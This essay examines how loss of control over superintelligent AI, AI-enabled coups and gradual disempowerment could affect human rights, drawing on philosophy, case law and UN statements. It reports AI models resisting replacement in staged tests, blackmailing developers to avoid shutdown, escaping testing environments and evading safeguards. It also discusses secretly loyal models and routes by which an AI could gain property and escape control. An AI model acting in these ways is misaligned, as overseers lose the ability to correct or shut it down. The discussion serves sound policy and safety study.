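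## What would loss of control mean for human rights?

If people lost control of a superintelligent system, as the pessimists among these experts fear, it might kill everyone, leaving nobody to have rights. Any survivors might still be entitled to human rights but have no way to enforce them.

The threat to human rights depends heavily on how powerful the system is, and would be worst if it took over. A system that escaped its operators but controlled very little would threaten people in roughly the way a criminal gang does, and courts, police and elections would continue to function.

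### Do rights depend on rank?

The philosopher Risse (2018), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the central idea behind human rights, the inviolability of human life, tacitly assumes that humans rank above other forms of life, which deserve less protection. No other species has been able to challenge this. The best that animals could hope for, he writes, was a place as pets, livestock or zoo exhibits, because people control the conditions in which animals live. People might be unable to keep a superintelligent machine subordinate, and it might be morally as well as intellectually superior to them. In the 2019 version of the article, Risse calls this prospect "highly speculative".

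The usual reply is that rights rest on human dignity, not on superior intelligence. The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights refers to the inherent dignity of "all members of the human family". A newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia have the same right to life as a Nobel laureate. If people do not lose rights when they meet someone more intelligent, it is hard to see why they would lose them when someone builds a more intelligent machine. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. If dignity is a rank of this kind, granting it to another being would not lower those who already hold it.

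But the source of dignity matters. Article 1 of the Declaration describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". If dignity comes from those qualities, a machine with more of both has at least as good a claim to it as any person. If it comes simply from being human, no machine can claim it, but it is harder to explain why a machine should respect it. A farmer would not be persuaded that cows have a special status just because they are cows.

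The dignity reply still shows that people would be entitled to their rights. A political prisoner has a right to liberty even while a dictator ignores it. Risse himself thinks special protection for humans is justified. Humanity's rank is a better explanation of why people have been able to secure their rights than of why they have them.

### Why a superior machine might respect people

Risse then asks whether a superintelligence would have reasons of its own to respect people. If David Hume was right that reason does not determine a being's values, a superintelligence could have any attitude toward people, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also implies.

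Immanuel Kant's moral theory gives more reason for hope. In Risse's summary, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so a being that values anything must also value its own capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so a machine that valued its own but violated theirs would contradict itself. Risse thinks people are arguably rational enough to count as such beings. A superintelligence might behave better than people do, since it would not share their bias towards their own small group. But many philosophers reject Kant's argument. A machine might value its capacity to choose only because it is useful, as a driver values her car, and could then be indifferent to other people's capacity to choose without contradicting itself.

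Thomas Hobbes based social order on fear. Without a shared authority, even peaceful people have reason to strike first, because they cannot be sure that others will hold back. Several superintelligences might set up a common authority for the same reason. Risse says it is unclear whether people would benefit. There is reason for doubt, because superintelligences could agree on terms that are fair to one another without considering human interests.

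Risse raises another possibility, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a superintelligence might respond appropriately to whatever is valuable, including the remarkable abilities of the human brain. Animals have remarkable abilities too, but people have mostly exploited them. Risse hopes a superintelligence would do better, but accepts that nobody can know.

Under any of these theories, people would depend on the machine's reasoning, fears or judgement, so Risse wants developers to align AI with human values long before it could overpower anyone. He favours human rights as the standard because they have broad global support. Others see this as ethical imperialism and would rather have AI absorb values from people everywhere. Risse also expects China to have little interest in a rights-based solution.

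Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar proposal in a November speech covered in The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. He suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration as its task. But Article 21 of the Declaration bases the authority of government on the will of the people, so a system that followed the whole Declaration would have to let people overrule it. If people lost control of the system, its training would have failed on at least this point.

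Risse and Livingston (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, ask what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines. A year earlier, Risse had suggested that machines would have to respect human rights even though they were strong enough to violate them, and would need proper protection themselves. He argues that if the mind is only a complex algorithm, people may have little choice but to give certain machines the same moral status as humans. Some people already feel inclined to do so. In 2007 an American colonel called off a mine-clearing exercise as inhumane because the robot kept crawling forward as it lost its legs one by one.

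The two obligations conflict when people decide whether to switch a machine off. If the machine has the moral status of a person, people may wrong it by switching it off whenever it worries them. But until they know it is safe, being able to switch it off protects everyone else's rights.

### A right with nobody to answer for it

A legal right is a claim on somebody. If a tenant has a right to heating, her landlord has a duty to provide it, and she can sue him if he does not. With human rights, the duty normally falls on a state. People have several ways to hold its rulers to account, but each depends on something a superintelligence could take away.

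| Means of holding a ruler to account | What it depends on | Why it could fail against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Officials carry out the court's orders | Nobody can enforce an order against the system |
| Sanctions | The ruler wants something that others can withhold | The system can take what it needs |
| Election | The loser leaves office | The system holds no office and can ignore the result |
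| Rebellion | The ruler needs soldiers and workers | The system needs neither once machines do their jobs |

The table includes rebellion because the preamble to the Universal Declaration mentions that people may turn to it, as a last resort against tyranny, if the law does not protect their rights.

Human rights bodies already deal with rulers who reject their demands. In *HRC63*, a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) again called on Afghanistan's "de facto authorities", the Taliban, to withdraw their decrees against women and girls. Such appeals often fail, but the Taliban want diplomatic recognition and access to money abroad, which gives other governments some leverage.

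A closer precedent is a state that has lost control of part of its territory. In *Ilaşcu and Others v Moldova and Russia* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of four men whom a separatist regime had imprisoned in Transnistria. Moldova did not control the region, but the court held that it still had a duty to help the men by whatever diplomatic, economic and legal means were available to it. The court also held Russia responsible, because the regime survived through Russian support. A government that lost control of an AI system would similarly keep some duties, but there might be no other state to hold responsible. In the Norwegian scenarios, a state or company commands the AI, so there is still a human organisation to hold responsible for what the AI does.

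Victims might still sue the developer that let the system escape, or the government that failed to prevent it. Under international law, a state that breaks its obligations must stop the breach and make reparation for the harm. After a loss of control, the state could at best make reparation, because neither it nor a court could stop the system from killing more people.

Legally, the system itself might not have violated anyone's rights. A mudslide that kills people violates no rights because it has no legal duties, but the authorities can violate the right to life by failing to warn residents, as the European Court of Human Rights found against Russia in 2008. Similarly, if no law gave the machine duties, people could suffer everything that human rights are meant to prevent without the machine itself committing a violation. In a 2026 speech, the UN Secretary-General said that institutions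 designed to govern machines that follow commands are "not ready for machines that decide".

### What would fail in each right

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, is one of the treaties that gave the Declaration's promises legal force. Its provisions rely on people and institutions that can enforce them.

**Life.** Article 6 forbids arbitrary killing and requires the law to protect life. Suppose an AI system diverts a city's electricity to its own computers, the drinking-water pumps stop, and people die. Investigators could establish the cause, but prosecutors would have nobody to charge with the decision. The government also could not promise that the pumps would run next week.

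**Liberty.** Under Article 9, anyone in detention can ask a court whether it is lawful, and the court can order their release. This protection works because jailers obey judges. An AI system beyond human control that ran a city's vehicles and door locks might confine a whole district during an epidemic, perhaps for good medical reasons. The doors would stay locked even if a judge found the confinement excessive and ordered it to end.

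**Privacy.** Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with private life. Risse imagines sensors that check people's health even in the shower, which people might welcome because doctors could catch illnesses early. Today a patient can often ask who holds her records, and a regulator may be able to order a company to delete them, but nobody could verify that an uncontrollable system had done so. Losing privacy would also make other rights harder to recover, because people trying to regain control would need to plan without the system monitoring them.

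**Political participation.** Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine elections. After a takeover, elections might continue but decide little. In the provinces of British India after 1919, elected ministers ran education and public health, while the governors kept control of finance and the police. Similarly, people under a superintelligence might vote on parks and school timetables but have no say in how much of the country's electricity the superintelligence's computers used. They would lose this right even if the system never hurt anybody, because they could not vote out whatever held the real power.

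**Effective remedy.** Article 2 requires states to provide and enforce a remedy when somebody violates a right. The system might offer to hear complaints itself. Risse notes that an AI program predicted the outcomes of hundreds of cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy, and he expects that greater accuracy would tempt courts to let AI decide cases. In a country that had already done so, the system might judge complaints about its own conduct. Its rulings might be fair, but anyone who disagreed would have no other body to appeal to.

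### Would a kind ruler violate rights?

A superintelligence might use its power to cure diseases and prevent wars, and otherwise leave people alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with a person's choices, people under such a system could be freer than they are now.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom differently, as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, even if the other never uses it. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discusses Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do nearly everything she wants, but nineteenth-century law and custom would let him stop her whenever he liked. Because she depends on his goodwill, Pettit says he dominates her. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this idea to superintelligence. He argues that people under a friendly superintelligence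 would resemble well-treated pets, whose comfort lasts as long as their owner wishes.

Morgan Luck disagrees in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), arguing that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. He compares the superintelligence to God. In traditional belief, God has unlimited power over people and they cannot remove him, yet believers do not usually regard this as a misfortune.

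The comparison usefully distinguishes domination from cruelty, but believers hold that God is good by nature and cannot become anything else, whereas a machine's goodness would depend on how a company had trained it. Some atheists object even to the idea of rule by God. Christopher Hitchens called the God of the Bible a celestial dictator.

A better argument for Luck's conclusion starts from how people live now. In September Türk counted more than 60 wars involving at least one state, and he described governments that shoot protesters and execute prisoners. If such a government already denies a woman a vote, a fair trial and an education, she would lose very little political freedom under a benevolent AI and might live years longer. Citizens of a working democracy would lose much more freedom. Whether a benevolent takeover would leave people worse off overall therefore depends partly on how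 they lived before it.

The argument also depends on whether the kindness would last. Torvald can change his mind, but designers might build a system whose aims could not change. Its power would then seem less arbitrary, and more like that of a constitution nobody can amend. But the designers' mistakes would also become permanent. For example, a system built in 1750 to serve its makers' idea of the common good might have enforced slavery forever.

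Even a system that was certain to be kind would leave some rights unmet. People might in practice enjoy life, liberty and privacy, but they would have no genuine vote over whatever governed them, and it could withdraw any remedy they had. Luck may be right that this would be bearable, or even worth accepting in return for peace and health, but people would still lose rights that the Covenant guarantees.

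### What Türk said in September 2026

Türk raised the possibility of losing control of AI in his 7 September speech, most of which was about war, repression and inequality. He said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". According to Global Issues' *AI*, which reprints the UN's report, he added that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off.

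CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* took Türk's remark about escape as a reference to the attack on Hugging Face. His remark about blackmail matches tests that Anthropic ran on its own and other companies' models. Türk mentioned both in one sentence without distinguishing the real attack from the staged blackmail, although they are very different kinds of evidence.

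Turk also did not explain how AI would threaten humanity's existence. His office said the risks included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems (Farge, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*). Those harms would be serious, but a country can recover from most disruptions.

Türk went further in a statement on 14 September. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he said that AI puts every human right at risk, including the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. He argued that AI agents increase the danger because they act on goals with little or no supervision. He also said recent events had shown that advanced systems could evade safeguards, use deception and pursue objectives in ways their developers did not expect. *ONU cere statelor să intervină urgent în cursa pentru dezvoltarea inteligenței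 artificiale* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian press report, quotes a more specific warning that whole populations could lose drinking water, heating and financial services.

The security tests of July 2026 support what Türk said about deception and safeguards. None of them disrupted a water supply, so that part of his statement is a forecast. He also listed harms that can occur without a loss of control, such as discrimination and surveillance, where the AI may be doing what its owner wants. His claim that all rights are at risk is easier to defend if it covers both kinds of harm, but it then gives little indication of how likely a loss of control is.

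Dima reports that President Trump and several of his allies publicly opposed slowing AI development the day before the statement. They were responding to the head of Anthropic, who had just recommended a slowdown, not to Türk's argument about rights. That month, Cal Newport criticized Anthropic's employees on the grounds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. His criticism also applies to Türk, to the extent that Türk relied on the fears of people in the industry.

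Part of his argument holds even if those fears are exaggerated. In his November speech he said that five companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He added that people discussing the chance that AI will cause a collapse of civilisation should ask "who decides what chances we take?" (The Straits Times). If developers are taking even a small risk of ending self-government, the right to take part in public affairs gives citizens a claim to a say in whether to take that risk.

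### Legal personality for AI

In the September statement, Türk also said that AI systems should not have legal personality, and that identifiable humans must remain responsible for what AI agents do (The Tribune). A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Companies are the usual example, but some countries have extended the status to temples and a river. *From Slaves to Synths?* distinguishes between granting the status because it is useful (an instrumental reason) and granting it because the entity deserves it (an inherent reason).

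In the best-known instrumental proposal, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist. The manufacturer and the owner blame each other, and the cyclist cannot prove that either was careless. If the robot were a legal person with a compulsory insurance fund, she could sue it and collect damages.

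But *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that if the robot owns nothing, the right to sue it is worthless, and the manufacturer can use the robot to avoid liability. The comparison with companies also fails, because a company's decisions can be traced to people. Lawmakers could protect the cyclist just as well by making the owner liable and requiring him to buy insurance. The European Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

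In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and misaligned AI systems of about human ability would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, no matter what the other did, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the benefit to people and the second is the benefit to the AI.

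| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI therefore attacks whatever people do, and people attack too, which leaves each side with 1.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AI systems could trade. If trade adds 4 to the value of mutual peace for each side, bringing it to 7, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. War is still possible, since each side would attack if it expected the other to, but peace can now last if they trust each other.

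In this example, trade must be worth more than 2 to the AI, or attacking is still its better option. A superintelligence that could do every job better and more cheaply than people might gain very little from trading with them. It might also want the land and electricity they use. The example also assumes that people can do real damage if they fight. A system beyond human control would lose much less in a war and would not need a court to protect its property. The proposal is therefore most promising for AI systems that people could still restrain or at least resist.

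Granting these rights could also help such systems escape control. An AI with property could buy computing power, hire staff and pay lawyers. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". If lawmakers made an AI a legal person so that it could be sued, it might claim this protection against a government that wanted to seize its computers. Voting rights would be riskier still, because a program could copy itself until its copies outnumbered the human voters.

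The inherent reason is harder to dismiss on grounds of safety. If some machines could suffer, people would owe them something even if it was inconvenient. *From Slaves to Synths?* denies that today's systems meet this standard, and warns that people are quick to see a moral being in anything that behaves socially. If a machine did meet it, lawmakers could protect it from cruelty, as they protect animals, without giving it the right to own property or vote. Salib and Goldstein think such protection would do little for human safety. Economic rights might persuade a machine to keep the peace, but they would also give it more power.

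## Could AI that stays a tool still damage rights and social order?

A superintelligent AI that never disobeyed could still help its owner violate other people's rights. A government might use it to read every citizen's messages, or a bank might use it to refuse loans without giving a reason. It might work alone for months as an agent, but it would take all its aims from whoever commanded it, and people who expect AI to remain a tool would count that obedience as a success.

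### Seizing power without helpers

A dictator needs soldiers for protection, clerks to collect taxes and engineers to maintain the power supply, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check on power by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

Suppose a president unlawfully orders an election cancelled, and 200 officials have to help carry out the order. Each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to block the order. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 190 of the officials, that chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, because only ten people are left who might refuse, each with the same 2 per cent chance as before.

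In practice, officials don't decide independently. If the 200 officials worked in ten departments and everyone copied their department head, the order would have an 82 per cent chance of succeeding even without AI. A single refusal may also not be enough to stop an order. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor.

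The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of success with 200 officials | Chance of success with 10 officials and AI |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal blocks the order, and AI always obeys | 2% | 82% |
| The president can replace up to four officials who refuse | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One refusal blocks the order, and AI refuses nine unlawful orders in ten | 2% | 8% |

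The last row assumes that all the AI systems are copies of one model and make the same decision, so 190 copies provide only one chance of a refusal. The model would have to refuse about 98 per cent of unlawful orders to protect the election as reliably as the officials it replaced. The refusals of 1973 also caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months. Even a model that refused that often might cause no outcry if it declined an order in a private conversation.

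Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for AI systems in government and the army to follow the law by default rather than serve leaders blindly. But leaders have reasons to want loyal systems, and a war could rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, an army that fears a rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict.

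The head of an AI company might also make systems secretly loyal to himself. He could order one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought a model that would serve him in a coup. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed. The deceptions that researchers had trained into models by then were basic and easy to discover. Hiding the loyalty would become easier if AI did most of the company's research, because fewer employees would be able to notice it.

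This argument assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, that robots will be able to do a soldier's job, and that armies and ministries will rely on both. Davidson and colleagues show that AI could remove an important obstacle to a coup, but not that a coup is likely. They don't say how many leaders would try to seize power, and they note that coups have been rare in stable democracies.

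Better alignment would not necessarily help, because a developer could align a system with one person's wishes. A plot by people could also end in a takeover by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, points out that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power for him and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, the plotter would have done most of the work of its takeover.

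### Should AI obey its owner?

An AI that refused unlawful orders would restore part of the protection that human officials provide. But people could not then rely on it to obey every order, and fears of an AI takeover start with machines that resist human control.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, looked for this conflict in language models. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a list of principles, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. They wrote three lists. The first described a virtuous agent with a sense of dignity and projects of its own. The second described a subordinate whose goals come from somebody else, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". The third set out general principles for helpful and harmless behaviour.

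To measure the danger of losing control, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with 779 statements, such as one about gaining as much power and influence as possible. They also gave larger models jobs at fictional organisations and let them read staff emails about a coming decision, such as a plan to replace the model. The researchers recorded how often each model acted against the decision. To measure misuse, they tested whether models would help with things like cyberattacks, harassment and weapons.

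The subordinate models were the least likely to resist people or seek power, but the most likely to help with harmful requests, because a model that follows instructions against its own judgement will follow a criminal's instructions too. The virtuous models resisted people more but were much harder to misuse.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how dangerous either kind of model would be. Asking the employer to reconsider counted as acting against the decision, and so did attempting blackmail. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that their scores do not show what a more independent AI would want or how it would treat people. Most of the models they trained were much smaller than the leading ones, and they have not yet directly tested harmful orders from someone in authority, the case that matters most for a coup.

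Their results also don't show that developers must choose between the two dangers. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still hand over his rifle when his commander dismisses him. An AI could refuse to help cancel an election but still let people switch it off. The president could then look for a system that would help, but that would take time, and somebody might discover his plan.

Such an AI would still need to know which orders were unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law supports them. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems usually have less context than people and are easier to fool. For example, the president could falsely tell the AI that the court had approved his order.

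### Governments that need their citizens less

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives could slowly erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a single transformative advance in AI. States and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, and that reason weakens as AI takes over these roles.

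According to the description of *Highlights*, a podcast episode with Davidson, democracies came to dominate after the Industrial Revolution because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. Artificial general intelligence might reverse this.

Suppose a government could save £4 billion by closing public clinics, and workers threaten to strike if it does. If people do all the country's work, the strike would cost £10 billion, so the government keeps the clinics open. Once machines do 70 per cent of the work, the same strike would cost only £3 billion. The government would then save money by closing the clinics, so workers would still have the right to strike but it would no longer protect them.

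This argument leaves out elections. A minister who expects to lose her seat if the clinics close will keep them open, regardless of how much harm a strike would do. A government may look after people who do no paid work, as it does with pensioners and children. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear that a government would treat people as well if almost nobody worked, since pensioners could no longer rely on the bargaining power of their working relatives.

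Oil states offer a partial comparison. A government that lives on oil revenue can pay its police without collecting much tax, and several such governments give their citizens very little say. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, though, so its history doesn't show that such institutions would survive an economy that could run without people.

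*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route from lost jobs to a much broader loss of control, in which AI spreads because it is useful, people lose their jobs, and some can no longer afford the basics. Nobody intends this result, so there is no attacker to stop. Much of the work of preventing harm would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

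Handing decisions to AI could become hard to reverse if people lose the skills to make them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo. In his account, people hand decisions to AI because AI is more efficient, lose the abilities they no longer use, and eventually become unable to resist. The post accepts that lost ability contributes to disempowerment, but disagrees with Sahoo about when the decline begins.

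Citizens who lost their wages could still have an income if they held shares in AI companies through pension funds or the state. But their influence would then depend on property instead of work, so it would be only as secure as the laws that protected their shares. A government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation might find it easier to change those laws.

People might also act long before they became powerless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is far from certain. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and angry voters could demand taxes on AI or limits on its use. Governments have often protected farmers and other groups at some economic cost, so they might limit AI despite the usual objection that their country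 would fall behind its rivals.

Workers plausibly lose bargaining power when employers need them less. Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim, because voters, courts and owners would all have to fail to make up for that loss. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can manage the risk, but expect this to take regulation, international coordination and new research.

### People who need one another less

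AI might weaken society even if it gave everyone what they wanted. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a short public talk, predicts that the greatest effects of AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well". People with such tools would rely less on one another.

This matters for human rights because people often defend their rights together. Suppose a landlord turns down the heating in a block of flats. Today the tenants might form an association and take him to court. If each tenant had an AI that could negotiate a private discount, each might be better off that winter, but the association might never form. If the landlord later stopped negotiating, the tenants would have no association to turn to.

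In a joint report, the Norwegian Board of Technology and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025) mention early signs of such reliance on machines. Chatbots advise lonely people, AI companions offer unconditional love, and nursing home residents grow attached to robot animals. They also warn that people's judgement may weaken if they leave their decisions to machines, much as people who always use satellite navigation become worse at finding their way.

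But depending on other people can be bad. A disabled man who needs his brother's help to wash and dress may have to put up with being bullied, and a robot could free him. Nora in *A Doll's House* would have been freer if she had not depended on her husband. Whether AI makes such people more independent depends on who controls it. If the man's robot stops working when he misses a payment, he depends on a company with no family tie to him instead of on his brother.

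The essay calls its story speculative and tells readers not to expect much rigour. It gives a reason to watch for a decline in cooperation but does not establish that one will happen. People already use machines and insurance for much of the help they once got from neighbours, yet they still form unions and friendships. Some experts in Elon University's canvassing, including Cortês, Fisher and colleagues in *The Essays–Chapter 7*, want to protect face-to-face relationships, for example by creating physical sanctuaries and taking breaks from AI.

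### Four scenarios for 2030

In a December 2025 report, Teknologirådet and NIM imagine Norway in 2030 under four arrangements for controlling superintelligence and examine how each would affect human rights.

| Who has control | What could improve | Rights most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Faster public services and shorter waits for health care | All rights, especially privacy, equal treatment, free expression and access to a court |
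| States | Health, welfare and emergency planning | Privacy, free expression, fair procedures and political rights |
| Global institutions | Living standards, with rights protected much as they are today | Civil and political rights in authoritarian regions |
| Everyone and no one | Cheap AI and some medical breakthroughs | All rights, because no state can protect them |

In the company scenario, Norway buys superintelligent services from American and Chinese firms. Waiting lists shrink and people are pleased. When officials ask about an error, the company replies that it sells the service "as is" and that the state is responsible for how the service is used. Norway still has duties to its citizens, but it can't inspect the system, and its courts have no jurisdiction over it. A patient could sue the state without finding out why the system refused her treatment. The benefits also go mainly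 to people who can pay or who give the company useful data.

In the state scenario, Norway spends part of its oil fund on its own superintelligence. Public services improve, and the police can act before a serious crime happens. To do this they have to know a great deal about everyone, so people start to avoid opinions that the system might class as dangerous. Despite a supervisory body and an ethics council, people find it increasingly hard to overrule the system's recommendations. The government gains more from the system than parliament or the courts do, and threats from other countries give the government a reason to claim emergency powers. This could bring Norway close to the situation Davidson and colleagues fear, without a coup.

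In the global control scenario, American and Chinese intelligence agencies discover that their countries' AI systems have been communicating without permission and have made identical scientific discoveries from both countries' secret data. This frightens the great powers into agreeing on a "red line" protocol that forbids AI to do certain things without human involvement, such as changing its own code or taking control of military forces. Teknologirådet and NIM think human rights could do best in this scenario, though standards would differ between regions because authoritarian states would insist on weaker political rights.

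In the last scenario, open and leaked models give superintelligence to states, activists, criminals and private individuals. One model develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and somebody uses the same model to create resistant bacteria. Wealthy people buy private protection, while the state can no longer protect everyone else.

The four scenarios are not forecasts. Teknologirådet and NIM assume that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and don't give a probability for any scenario. Teknologirådet writes in its English summary that the scenarios "do not point to a single correct answer". Both organizations also define superintelligence as autonomous, and some systems in the last two scenarios act without human direction, so only the first two are close to AI remaining a tool.

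Teknologirådet and NIM call state control decisive because of the dangers of company control, since a state has legal duties and people can hold it to account. But they also describe how a state with superintelligence could weaken the courts and parliament that are supposed to hold it to account. A legal duty is therefore not enough unless other institutions have the power to enforce it. Teknologirådet and NIM conclude that transparency and a distribution of power are important.

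### Could the same tools protect people?

AI could also help people stand up to governments and companies. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use it to draft a complaint, and a local reporter could use it to search ten thousand pages of council contracts for signs of corruption. This work is expensive today, so officials may escape scrutiny because nobody has the time to do it. Teknologirådet and NIM think open and accurate use of superintelligence could make election fraud harder.

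Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because people have long formed collective systems that can do more than any individual, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social* reports that he wants AI to help people, organisations and societies think together, instead of acting as an autonomous rival. Such a tool might show the tenants in the block of flats that they all had the same complaint, which would make it easier for them to form an association.

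The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI doing so by itself. He argues that if an AI did threaten humanity, people could use other AIs of comparable power against it. The same defence might work against a human dictator who used AI, but only if the dictator's opponents had comparable AI.

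Giving everyone the same model would not make them equally powerful, because some could run far more copies than others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. The higher figure is more than one copy for every person alive. If a tax office could use a thousand copies to look for faults in a critic's accounts, it might overwhelm the critic's single copy, even if that copy gave excellent advice.

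Giving everyone more powerful AI would also help the people who want to make dangerous bacteria. The case for wide access is strongest for tools that help people understand and challenge decisions, and weakest for tools that help build weapons. A single general model may do both, so its developers would have to restrict some uses without deciding which political causes people can use it for.

Wide access is also most useful while other institutions still work. An AI can find the law a minister has broken, but a judge has to rule against him and the police have to enforce the ruling. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislatures to build technical expertise, several independent groups to have access to the most capable AI, and armies to buy from more than one supplier. They want these measures in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. They accept that a powerful leader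 could remove many of them while seizing power, but they think a leader acting alone could not remove others, such as government oversight of AI companies.

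## What do law and human rights bodies ask of states and companies?

Human rights law requires states to act before a catastrophe happens. In General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life in Article 6. It said states must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, as long as the measures do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. A state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The Committee applied this duty to one use of AI when it wrote that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would respect the right to life.

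Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights imposes a similar duty. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew or ought to have known of the danger and did too little about it.

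These duties are weakest where companies build the most advanced AI. The European Convention does not apply to the United States or China. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its courts cannot apply the rights in it directly. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it.

### Is a disputed risk foreseeable?

The European Court's strictest test comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The court held that the police had a duty to act only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person. The risk from a superintelligence that nobody has built would not meet that test.

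The European Court of Human Rights requires less certainty about harm when a dangerous activity threatens a whole area. For decades, criminals dumped and burned toxic waste near Naples. Scientists could not prove that the pollution had made any particular resident ill, but in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025) the court held that this uncertainty did not excuse the state from investigating the danger and protecting people. The judgment is probably the best precedent for acting on a disputed risk, but the waste was already there, while experts disagree about whether a superintelligence can exist.

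The court's 2024 climate judgment against Switzerland dealt with harm that lies largely in the future, and it relied heavily on reports by the UN's climate panel, which reflect a broad scientific consensus. AI researchers have no comparable consensus on loss of control. The nearest equivalent is a June 2026 warning by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). After that warning and the security tests that went wrong in July, a government could not easily claim that it had not been warned.

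The UN human rights office made a similar point in a report it published the same month. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the office says a state's duty begins when harm is foreseeable, whether or not officials know about it. States cannot plead ignorance of risks that scientists have already documented. But the documented risks are things like biased decisions and automated errors, and a court would have to go much further to apply this duty to an AI takeover.

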